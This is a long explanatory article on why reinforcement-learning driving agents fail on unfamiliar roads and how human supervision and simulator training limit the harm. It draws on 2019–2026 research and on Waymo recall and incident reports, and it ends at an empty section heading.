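# Training a driving agent on unfamiliar roads: why it makes dangerous errors and how human supervision limits the harm

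## What a learning driver is and what makes a road unfamiliar to it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to get high scores more often. In autonomous driving, the program, called the agent, controls a car's steering, throttle and brake. An agent that drives well on the roads it practised on can still crash on a road whose shape, rules or surface its training did not include. One way to limit the harm is to have a human supervisor who watches the agent and can override it.

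### One car at one junction

Several times a second, a driving agent turning left across oncoming traffic receives an observation, which is the data about the scene available to it at that moment. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds the observation from camera images, the car's speed, navigation data such as the next target point, and a short text prompt. The agent responds with an action. At the lowest level, an action is three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. Many current systems instead output a short planned path, which a conventional controller turns into wheel and pedal commands. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and nowadays it is a neural network.

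One attempt at the drive is an episode. During it, the agent collects reward, a score that a programmer has defined in advance. Shi and colleagues reward progress along the route, reduce that reward for lesser faults, and subtract a hard penalty for a collision or for running a red light, either of which also ends the episode. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, use only plus 1 for reaching the goal and minus 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road.

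Neither formula contains the advice "wait for a gap", so the agent has to discover it through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In practice, the policy produces a spread of possible actions and the training software draws one at random, so at the junction the agent sometimes pulls out in front of a car. In *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, the random draw happens only in training; at test time the car takes the most probable action.

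To compare actions, the agent learns to estimate their value, which is the total reward it can expect from this point on. Later reward counts for less because each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose pulling out now ends in a collision one time in ten, and a collision ends the episode. With the weights of Wang and colleagues, and ignoring the short time the turn takes, pulling out is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.825. Waiting five seconds for a clear gap always succeeds, but if the discount shrinks a reward five seconds away to 0.8 of its size, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the agent pulls out.

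The odds and the discount in that calculation are invented, and Wang and colleagues also keep their policy close to one trained on human driving, which should discourage such gambles. The calculation still shows a problem that matters for supervision, which is that under an ordinary reward, enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a collision. Raising the penalty from 0.75 to 100 lowers the risk at which this agent stops gambling from about 11 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The agent still accepts some risk, whereas a catastrophe is by definition an outcome that the supervisor would not accept even once.

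### Copying people first

Imitation learning does not use a reward. The engineer collects pairs of observations and what a human driver did next, then adjusts the policy until its output differs as little as possible, on average, from the human's. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. For the left turn, the training data would be thousands of recordings of people turning left, which can be collected without any crashes.

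The recordings have gaps, however. Each one shows a single outcome even where several actions would have been fine, as *DriveZero* points out, and it rarely shows a driver recovering from serious trouble. Closeness to the human is also a crude measure of quality. Yang and colleagues describe two paths that are equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking. Small errors can also add up once the copy drives by itself, as the next section explains.

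So developers now mostly combine the two methods. Yang and colleagues describe a standard two-stage recipe for end-to-end models, in which a single network turns camera images into a driving plan. Imitation comes first, followed by "post-training", of which reinforcement learning is one major form. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes imitation as the starting point of most such models. Shi and colleagues followed this recipe, using about 3.1 million recorded samples for imitation and then 100 million samples of trial and error in 64 parallel copies of CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. On a benchmark of 36 long routes, their model succeeded on none after imitation and on a quarter after reinforcement learning, so it still failed on three-quarters of them.

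The trial and error can also happen outside an artificial town. *PerlAD* (2026) runs it in a schematic world built from recorded data, without rendering images, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) runs it inside a learned model of how traffic scenes unfold. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) use scenes reconstructed in three dimensions from the logs of real drives. Rendering those scenes takes a lot of computation, so they first train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning on bare maps and boxes. The teacher then corrects the camera-based model as that model drives through the reconstructed scenes. They think nobody has yet demonstrated reinforcement learning of camera-based models at the scale that better-than-human driving would need.

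Some learning drivers begin trial and error without first copying people. *DriveZero* trains a randomly initialised network in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, taking only the scenes and goals from human logs. A camera-based model then copies the resulting driving behaviour. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) also uses no human demonstrations. But the typical learning driver of 2026 has already copied habits from people when it begins trial and error.

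### Three ways for a road to be unfamiliar

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "context" for everything that stays fixed during one episode but differs between episodes. In driving, this includes the town, the weather, the road surface and the destination. An engineer trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another. The obvious measure of generalisation is the drop in reward between the two sets, but according to the survey it should not be relied on alone, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both. A road context can be unfamiliar in at least three ways, which differ in what the agent is missing.

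The mildest kind of unfamiliar road has a new layout made of known elements. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an agent in the MetaDrive simulator on 20 scenarios built from typical road blocks with randomly placed obstacles. A twenty-first scenario built from the same blocks would be new only in its arrangement, but a new arrangement can be enough to cause trouble. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes behaviour consistent with a bias in the training data, where most construction zones were on the right-hand side of the road. A model trained on such data may have learned little about construction zones on the left, even though the data included plenty of construction zones.

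A new kind of element is a harder case, such as the first roundabout for an agent that has only met crossroads. The agent has never been rewarded for giving way to circulating traffic, and its habits from crossroads may not carry over. Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with Gigaflow, an earlier system that trained driving policies in simulation. Its scenes left out construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians, so a policy trained there would first meet them on the road, however many miles it had driven in simulation. Their own simulator adds these elements, but this approach only covers the elements that its designers think to include.

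A road can also be unfamiliar because its rules or conditions have changed. It may look much the same, but the right action, or the effect of an action, is different. Driving on the other side of the road is the classic example. When Wang and colleagues moved a policy from Boston to Singapore without further training, it reached its goal in 42 per cent of test scenarios. After practice in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, it did so in over 90 per cent. The cities also differ in road geometry, so the 42 per cent does not isolate the effect of switching sides. Mirroring the old data does not reliably solve the problem. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) found that training on mirrored American footage alone misled a steering network on left-hand roads, while mirrored footage followed by fine-tuning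 helped.

The British company Wayve took its system in the opposite direction, from the UK to the United States. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance lagged at first, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data. UKTN (2025) reports that, with 500 hours, Wayve said the system performed as well as it did in the UK. Both reports rely on Wayve's figures for its own product.

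Wu and colleagues report that their policies learned to drive on the left without explicit supervision. A plausible reason is that their simulator penalises travel against the direction of the current lane, which is wrong on either side of the road, whereas a model that copies American drivers can learn to keep right. If so, how unfamiliar a new country's roads are to an agent depends partly on how it was trained.

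In the terms of the 2021 survey, weather alters what the agent observes and the road surface alters what follows from an action. A flood does both while the map stays the same. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company, filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in April 2026 because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The company tightened its weather restrictions and sent out an interim update while it worked on a full remedy. Flooding was still a problem in November, when Waymo suspended service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic, though this is a much better failure than driving into the water (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both events show how a change of conditions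 can affect a finished driving system, but they are not evidence about trial-and-error learning in particular.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. Depending on what the training contained, a closed ramp could be a new arrangement of signs and lanes, a new kind of element, or a change in the rule about where one may drive. Because whether a road is unfamiliar depends on the agent, anyone judging the risk needs the agent's training record as well as the map.

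### Harm while the agent learns, and harm afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error can hurt people both during and after training. During training, the danger comes from exploration. Li and colleagues list unsafe manoeuvres during training among the main obstacles to reinforcement learning on real vehicles, and *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that exploring agents often get into dangerous situations, many of them irrelevant to the skill they need. After training, the agent can stop choosing actions at random, and the danger comes from what it has failed to learn.

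A method may reduce harm during training without reducing the harm the finished policy does. If all the practice takes place in a simulator, nobody is injured during training, but the finished policy may still crash at its first real roundabout. A vigilant supervisor on a real road may keep the training log free of violations by stopping every dangerous action, but if the agent learns nothing from the corrections, it will be as dangerous when the supervisor leaves as it was on the first day. Anyone assessing a training method therefore needs to count safety violations during training separately from those the finished policy commits when driving alone on held-out layouts (ones that the engineers kept out of training).

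An overall driving score can improve while at-fault collisions become more frequent, so collisions need to be counted separately. Da Col and colleagues tested two models on 441 held-out scenes, and their method raised the scene score of both. The at-fault collision rate fell from 18.6 to 13.5 per cent for one model but rose from 10.2 to 23.4 per cent for the other, whose score rose from 26.5 to 41.8.

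### The supervisor's two ways to intervene

Li and colleagues define the action the car carries out as a_b = I·a_h + (1 − I)·a_n, where a_n is the action the agent proposes and a_h is the action the human supervisor chooses. The switch I is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, so an intervention replaces the agent's action with the supervisor's.

In a block, the supervisor overrides the agent for a single step. If the agent at the junction proposes to accelerate, the supervisor substitutes the brake before the car moves, and the agent makes the next decision. In a takeover, the supervisor keeps control until the danger has passed, braking, waiting for the gap and perhaps completing the turn. The model that Ren and colleagues study makes a new plan ten times a second, far too often for a person to approve each one. A human supervising a moving car will therefore mostly use takeovers,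 while blocks suit a simulator that can pause for the person's decision, or a program that has learned to stand in for the person.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a driving model called ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track. A pedestrian dummy emerged into the car's path, and a safety driver was ready to brake. Before any post-training, the model completed one run in five without the safety driver braking to avert a collision. The braking limited the harm during the trial but did not make the model any fitter to drive alone. The number of interventions is a fair measure of how unfit it was.

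Some takeovers involve no human. The "expert" in Gao and colleagues' experiments is a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world. It takes over for 2.5 seconds when, for instance, it predicts a collision within one second. Ren and colleagues study takeovers by people in production cars in three Chinese cities, using recordings of the 30 seconds before and after each one. These drivers sometimes step in too late, and sometimes when the car's plan was reasonable. A crash was not always likely when they stepped in. Navigation accounted for 35.8 per cent of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 per cent.

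## Why skill on known roads fails on unfamiliar ones

An intervention stops a bad action but does not show why the agent chose it. Policies that drive well on their training roads fail elsewhere for several reasons, which often act together. Separating these reasons is useful because the supervisor has time to correct the car in some cases and almost none in others.

### Cues that held only on the training roads

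Training strengthens any pattern in the observations that leads to well-rewarded actions, even if the pattern has nothing to do with danger. For example, an agent might be trained in a town where every junction is a crossroads, and whenever it has to give way, the traffic with priority comes along a side street at a right angle. The rules "give way to anything about to cross my path" and "give way to cars in the side street" then produce the same actions and earn the same reward, so no amount of practice in that town will distinguish them. At a roundabout, the circulating cars arrive round a curve instead of from a side street, and an agent that has learned the second rule pulls out in front of them.

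Filos, Tigas and colleagues point out in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) that some simple strategies, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars, carry over to new places. But a network that learns to drive directly from sensor data may rely on features that accompany the right action without being the reason for it. Tests in the training town will not reveal this, because the same correlation holds there. An engineer has to test on a road where it does not hold, which means either guessing what the correlation is or trying many different roads.

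### Small errors that lead to new states

A policy that copies a driver learns only from situations the driver got into. If it turns into an unusually tight bend slightly late, the car ends up closer to the outer kerb than the human ever was. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and a poor one takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived an upper limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose the policy errs at a rate of e per step in the states the expert visits, a drive lasts T steps, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total damage. The expected total damage then exceeds the expert's by at most eT². The limit grows with the square of T because it assumes the worst case, in which every step after the first error is also bad. The probability that the first error falls on any given step is at most e. A first error on step one adds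 up to T, on step two up to T − 1, and so on down to 1 on the last step. Multiplying each of these by e and adding them up gives e × T(T + 1)/2, which is never more than eT².

Suppose a policy matches the expert 99.9 per cent of the time, so e = 0.001, on a drive of T = 1,000 steps. The drive lasts 50 seconds at 20 control steps a second, the rate in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving agents in the CARLA simulator. The ceiling on the expected penalty is eT² = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, which is also the largest penalty possible in 1,000 steps. The bound therefore doesn't rule out even a drive that is bad from start to finish. If each error stayed isolated, the expected penalty would be only eT = 1.

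The bound is a worst case. Even a car that never recovers from its first error would have about 368 bad steps on average, because the first error often comes late or not at all. The number depends heavily on whether the car can recover. If it always got back on course within a second, or 20 steps, it would have at most about 0.001 × 1,000 × 20 = 20 bad steps on average.

Trial and error helps here because the agent practises in the states its own mistakes produce, but it practises only on the training roads. On an unfamiliar road, e may be much higher than the value measured elsewhere, and the recoveries the agent has learned may not fit. For example, steering back to the middle of the lane is little use to a car that has entered a roundabout in the wrong lane.

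### Confident estimates where there is no data

A value network estimates the value of any action in any situation it observes, including situations unlike anything in its training, and its output doesn't show which estimates are unreliable. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting at the agent's first roundabout has a true value of 0.8 and pulling out 0.3. If its estimates were off by at most 0.05, as they are at familiar junctions, the agent would wait. At the roundabout they may be off by as much as 0.6, so it could estimate pulling out at 0.9 and waiting at 0.8, and pull out.

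Overestimates also spread from later steps of a drive to earlier ones. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward r for this step plus the highest value the network gives any action in the next state s′. If one of those values is too high, the maximum tends to select it, and the network then also overestimates the action that leads to s′.

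During training, the agent partly corrects such errors because it tries the overrated action, receives the penalty, and lowers its estimate of that action. After training, its estimates no longer change, so on a new road it can crash by taking an action it still overrates.

Kenton and colleagues trained nine networks in the same way, from different random starting weights, on a simple game with a patch of lava. On one map that none of them had trained on, one network gave its highest value to the move into the lava, while the average of all nine was highest for a safe move. Nobody could have told from the faulty network alone that its estimate was worse than the others'. Filos and colleagues found something similar in simulated driving, where they examined 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash. Four seconds before the crash, a single imitation model's own probability score gave no useful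 warning, but disagreement among several models did. Disagreement can still miss errors, since networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

### Errors that commit the car

In the crossroads example, the supervisor can still prevent the catastrophe by braking just before the car pulls out. Catastrophes that a correction just beforehand can prevent are called locally avoidable, but many catastrophes are not of this kind.

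An agent trained in a flat town might drive over the crest of a hill at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and find a stationary queue of cars 20 metres ahead. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. Even if it brakes instantly, it hits the queue at around 11 metres per second. The agent made its error several seconds earlier, when the road ahead looked empty and it chose too high a speed for the crest.

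Errors with delayed consequences are harder to learn from and harder to stop. The agent is penalized dozens of steps after the mistake, and it may have done everything right in between. A supervisor who checks only whether the next action is dangerous will keep approving actions until no safe one remains.

### Two games with lava

Kenton and colleagues (2019) measured how often agents with a perfect training record still meet a catastrophe on new maps. Their experiments used toy games that don't involve driving, but these games let the researchers cleanly separate training maps from test maps and count every catastrophe.

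The first game is a 5 × 5 grid with an agent, one lava cell and one goal. The agent scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava, and either ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 50 steps with a score of 0. The agent sees the whole map in one version, but in the other it sees only the 3 × 3 area around it and uncovers the rest as it moves. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training maps and trained each agent until it stopped improving. They then gave it one attempt at each new map, with no further learning. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as an unacceptable one.

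The plain DQN still walked into the lava on some unseen maps after training on 1,000 others. The new maps had the same rules and rewards, and only the layout, including the position of the lava, was different. Agents that failed to reach the goal often ended in the lava, though they could have run out of time harmlessly. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 maps, so enough variety can solve the problem in a game this small, but real roads vary far more than a grid of 25 cells.

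Two changes reduced catastrophes a good deal, even with very few training maps. The first was to choose actions using the averaged values of the ensemble of nine networks. The second was to add a danger classifier, a separate network that learned from the agent's simulated training episodes, not from a supervisor's decisions, which pairs of state and action led straight into the lava. On a test map, the classifier checked the agent's actions in order, starting with the highest-valued, and rejected any whose predicted chance of catastrophe was above a threshold. The agent took the first action that passed, and if none did, the episode ended.

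With more than 100 training maps, the agent that used the classifier solved fewer new maps than the plain DQN, possibly because the classifier rejected safe moves. Kenton and colleagues reasonably argue that in the real world, avoiding catastrophes matters much more than finishing. But ending an episode in a grid does no harm, whereas a car that stops in a live traffic lane may create a new danger.

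The second game was CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right of a level. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained sets of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Combining the five agents in a set, by majority vote or averaging, helped slightly with 10 training levels but made no significant difference with more. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did worse than a single plain agent. The researchers did not try the danger classifier in this game.

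Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ because a catastrophe in the grid happens exactly one step after the mistake, while in CoinRun the character jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two games also differ in their images, learning algorithms and general difficulty. The danger classifier would probably have struggled in CoinRun too. Kenton and colleagues note that it can block only an action taken just before the danger, and the fatal jump happens earlier than that. Disagreement among the five agents' value estimates did help somewhat to predict catastrophes, so it might be used to trigger an alarm.

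### Driving tests in new places

In 2020 Filos and colleagues studied similar questions in simulation. They trained driving policies on the drives of a rule-based autopilot in CARLA's Town01, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right-angled, none of which the training included. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an infraction. Each success rate below is based on 40 to 70 runs.

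| Policy | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from laser scans | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Imitation from a camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Imitation from the simulator's exact data | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| One model that scores whole plans | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

When other researchers trained the camera policy and the single plan-scoring model in Town01 and tested them in Town02, both had succeeded almost every time. A second town can therefore be a very easy or very hard test, depending on whether it contains a kind of element that the training town lacked.

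The third row is the most informative about causes because its policy read the state of the road directly from the simulator, which rules out perception errors. It still failed every roundabout, so for that method at least, the problem was what the policy had learned to do with the information.

The methods in the last two rows apply the ensemble idea to driving. Several models score each candidate plan, and in the final row the car follows the plan whose lowest score is highest, so a low score from one model can rule a plan out. This doubled the success rate on roundabouts, though more than half the runs still failed. It did not clearly reduce infractions per kilometre there. The camera policy, with 8 per cent success, had the lowest infraction rate, and the differences between methods are smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

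All of those policies learned by imitation. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports worse results for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Three agents practised in CARLA's Town 2 and then drove in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5. Averaged over the four new towns, they completed 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 per cent of their tasks. All three had the most trouble on the fast roads of Town 4 and the multi-level roads of Town 5. The tasks differ from those of 2020, so the figures are not evidence that driving agents have got worse, but they do show that practice by trial and error in one town does not prevent failure in others.

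The agent with the lowest success rate, which uses a vision-language model to judge risk during training, also had the slowest collisions in the new towns, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two agents. *DriveVLM-RL* presents this as a sign that the agent learned something about risk that carries over to unfamiliar roads, which may be right. But an agent that drives slowly everywhere would also collide at low speeds and finish few routes.

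Readers of such figures should check how the engineers chose which version of the agent to test. Training produces many saved versions, and if engineers keep the one that does best in the test town, that town no longer counts as unfamiliar. *Dreaming Across Towns* sets a good standard. Its agents train on six routes in each of Towns 05 and 06, and the twelve routes in Towns 03 and 04 are not used for training, fine-tuning or choosing the version.

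The same kind of gap appears between real cities. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.01 per cent of cases in Boston. In three districts of Singapore, the figure was 0.10 per cent (Queenstown), 0.45 per cent (One-North) and 0.51 per cent (Holland Village). The Singapore rates are roughly ten to fifty times as high, though these ratios are imprecise because the Boston figure is small and heavily rounded.

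Traffic keeps left in all three districts, so the change in driving side cannot explain why Holland Village had five times the collision rate of Queenstown. Distance from the human driver's path doesn't explain such differences well either. The planned paths in One-North and Queenstown were almost equally far from the recorded ones, at 1.06 and 1.08 metres, yet the collision rate in One-North was more than four times as high. Letting the model adapt as it encountered the new scenes closed between 8 and 45.5 per cent of the collision gap, with the least improvement in Holland Village, where the collision rate was highest. These tests compare plans with recordings, so they don't capture how errors compound when a bad plan changes the model's next input.

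Simulated practice also helped a great deal when Wang and colleagues moved policies in the other direction, from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, so the benefit is not specific to driving in Singapore. They used the same reward and settings throughout.

It is still hard to tell which differences between cities cause the failures. *CityGen* (2026) describes systematic evaluation of transfer between cities as limited and proposes what it calls the first benchmark for it. Light, textures and buildings change from city to city along with roads and driving conventions, and unfamiliar buildings call for a different remedy than an unfamiliar right-of-way rule.

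### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

Finished robotaxis also fail in unusual conditions, and filings with American regulators give some details. The cases here all involve Waymo, the largest American operator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

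These cars are not pure reinforcement learners. In its filings, Waymo describes hand-designed features, a component that predicts what other road users will do, and limits on where and when the cars may drive, but it does not explain how it trained the parts that learn. The failures have different causes and do not demonstrate the four mechanisms above.

They also have to be weighed against a great deal of uneventful driving. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week and that, by the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles, it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is little help in predicting how a car will behave when it first meets a flooded road.

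In the incident behind the flood recall of April 2026, the car had detected the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in its response, so better sensing alone would not have helped. Waymo's tighter weather restrictions did not change that response but kept the cars away from fast roads that might flood. This is a sensible stopgap, but it works only if someone predicts where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

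Cars drove into closed freeway lanes because of at least two kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the cases in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs, including six in Phoenix in April 2026, to a failure to recognise the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. The filing attributes these cases to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Misplaced priority is a different problem from poor recognition, because a car can identify a closed lane correctly and still enter it to avoid another hazard.

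Waymo's update addressed both by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight against other hazards, and making the car slow down when it might be in one. All the driverless cars had the update by June 29, but the problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the American site Carscoops, reports eight entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways, and three more cars entered a coned-off work area on November 9.

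California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active work zones and that one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, dates the attempted pass to November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. The June update may have handled the arrangements of signs and cones that engineers had already seen but missed some later ones, though a separate fault could have produced the same pattern.

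The other recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind that traffic. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an instruction once it lost sight of the person who gave it. The car had recognised the signal, so more practice at recognising hand signals would not have fixed this fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for it on November 6.

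American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus failures to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature for making way had not caused this behaviour before the release. Neither school buses nor the roads were new to the cars, but one component had changed, and the rest of the system responded badly to its new output.

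Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On November 24, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked the company about a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 violations, and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated the software.

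A different kind of error occurred on January 12, 2026, when a remote human assistant overruled a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus as it picked up children. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

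In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update had failed to stop the violations. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

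## What to train in simulation before going on the road

A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, so an engineer can let the agent make most of its mistakes there. The engineer generates many road layouts and sets aside whole types of layout for testing. The engineer then trains the agent on increasing numbers of the remaining layouts and plots how often it fails on the held-out ones. The plot helps the engineer decide whether more simulation is worthwhile and what the agent will have to learn on the road, under supervision.

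### Building roads from blocks

In 2020 CARLA had only about ten towns, all designed by hand. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a program that assembles road maps automatically, and *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) developed it into the simulator of that name. The maps consist of seven types of block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, T-junction, crossroads and roundabout. Each type has adjustable parameters, such as the number and width of its lanes and how sharply they bend.

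To build a map, the program picks a block type at random, draws its parameters, and rotates the block until one of its open ends fits an open end of the map. If the new block would cross an existing road, the program discards it and tries another. After a set number of failures, it removes the previous block and continues from there. It stops once the map has the requested number of blocks. It then adds rule-based cars with random destinations and, if the engineer wants them, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Traffic density needs to vary too, because the 2020 agents also became too closely fitted to the density they had practised in.

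MetaDrive runs at about 300 steps a second on an ordinary PC, against roughly 25 for CARLA in the 2020 comparison. It is faster because it doesn't render realistic images. In the main tests, the agent receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 240 directions, up to 50 metres away, along with its own speed and steering and the next points on its route. Good results in MetaDrive therefore don't show whether the agent could find the same obstacles in a camera image.

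### Holding out whole types of road

Engineers usually divide the maps at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain roundabouts, so the test measures only how the agent handles new arrangements of elements it knows. To test the agent on a new element, the engineer has to keep that element out of training. MetaDrive makes this easy because the user can specify which blocks a map contains. For example, the user can leave roundabouts out of the training maps and include at least one in every test map.

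One such test covers only a small sample of the ways a road can be new. Engineers can learn more by training six agents, each without one of the block types (leaving out straight road would make little sense), and testing each on the type it missed. The agent intended for the road can then train on all seven. The six results give a rough idea of how that agent will behave on an eighth type that nobody thought to build. Engineers can also hold out part of a range, for example by training on gentle bends and testing on tight ones. If they change the agent in response to a test failure, they need to hold out something new for the next test.

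A low score on a held-out type may only mean that the type is difficult. Wu and colleagues tested five policies, trained on different sets of maps, in several cities. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the policies averaged 0.544 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other cities of the same dataset. Their Las Vegas scores differed by only 0.025, even though one policy had trained on Las Vegas alone, so the low average had little to do with unfamiliarity. Training another agent on the held-out type and comparing the two agents' scores there will usually show whether the type is difficult or only unfamiliar.

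### What more training layouts achieve

In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues trained agents with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms on different numbers of generated maps, repeating each run five times. Agents trained on a single map did far worse on test maps than on the map they had trained on. As the number of training maps grew, agents kept succeeding more often on the test maps, while crashes and driving off the road fell sharply. With enough training maps, the agents did about as well on the test maps as on the training maps.

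That is encouraging, but both sets of maps came from the same seven blocks. The researchers also ran tests on scenes recorded by Waymo, using 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. Agents did better on the recorded test scenes when they had trained on more recorded scenes, but not when they had trained on more generated maps. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the number of training scenes at 100 and raised the share of recorded ones from none to all. Success on the recorded test scenes rose with that share.

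An engineer who plotted only the results on new generated maps would have seen steady progress and might have concluded that the agent was nearly ready. The plot therefore needs a separate curve for each held-out type, and another for crashes. A curve that is still improving is a reason to generate more maps of the same kind, while a flat one suggests that the training maps lack something. The size of the test set also limits what anyone can conclude. An agent that gets through 100 test scenes without a crash could still plausibly have a true crash rate of nearly 3 per cent.

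How training penalises crashes also matters. Li and colleagues tested an alternative to a fixed penalty, which counts the time steps spent in collisions, C, separately from the ordinary reward, R, and sets a limit, d, on the average of C. Training maximises the expected value of R − λ(C − d), where λ is the weight given to collisions. λ rises while the average of C is above the limit and falls once it is below. The engineer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be, but training still tolerates some collisions. In these tests the limit was an average of one time step in collision per episode.

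### Practice among copies of itself

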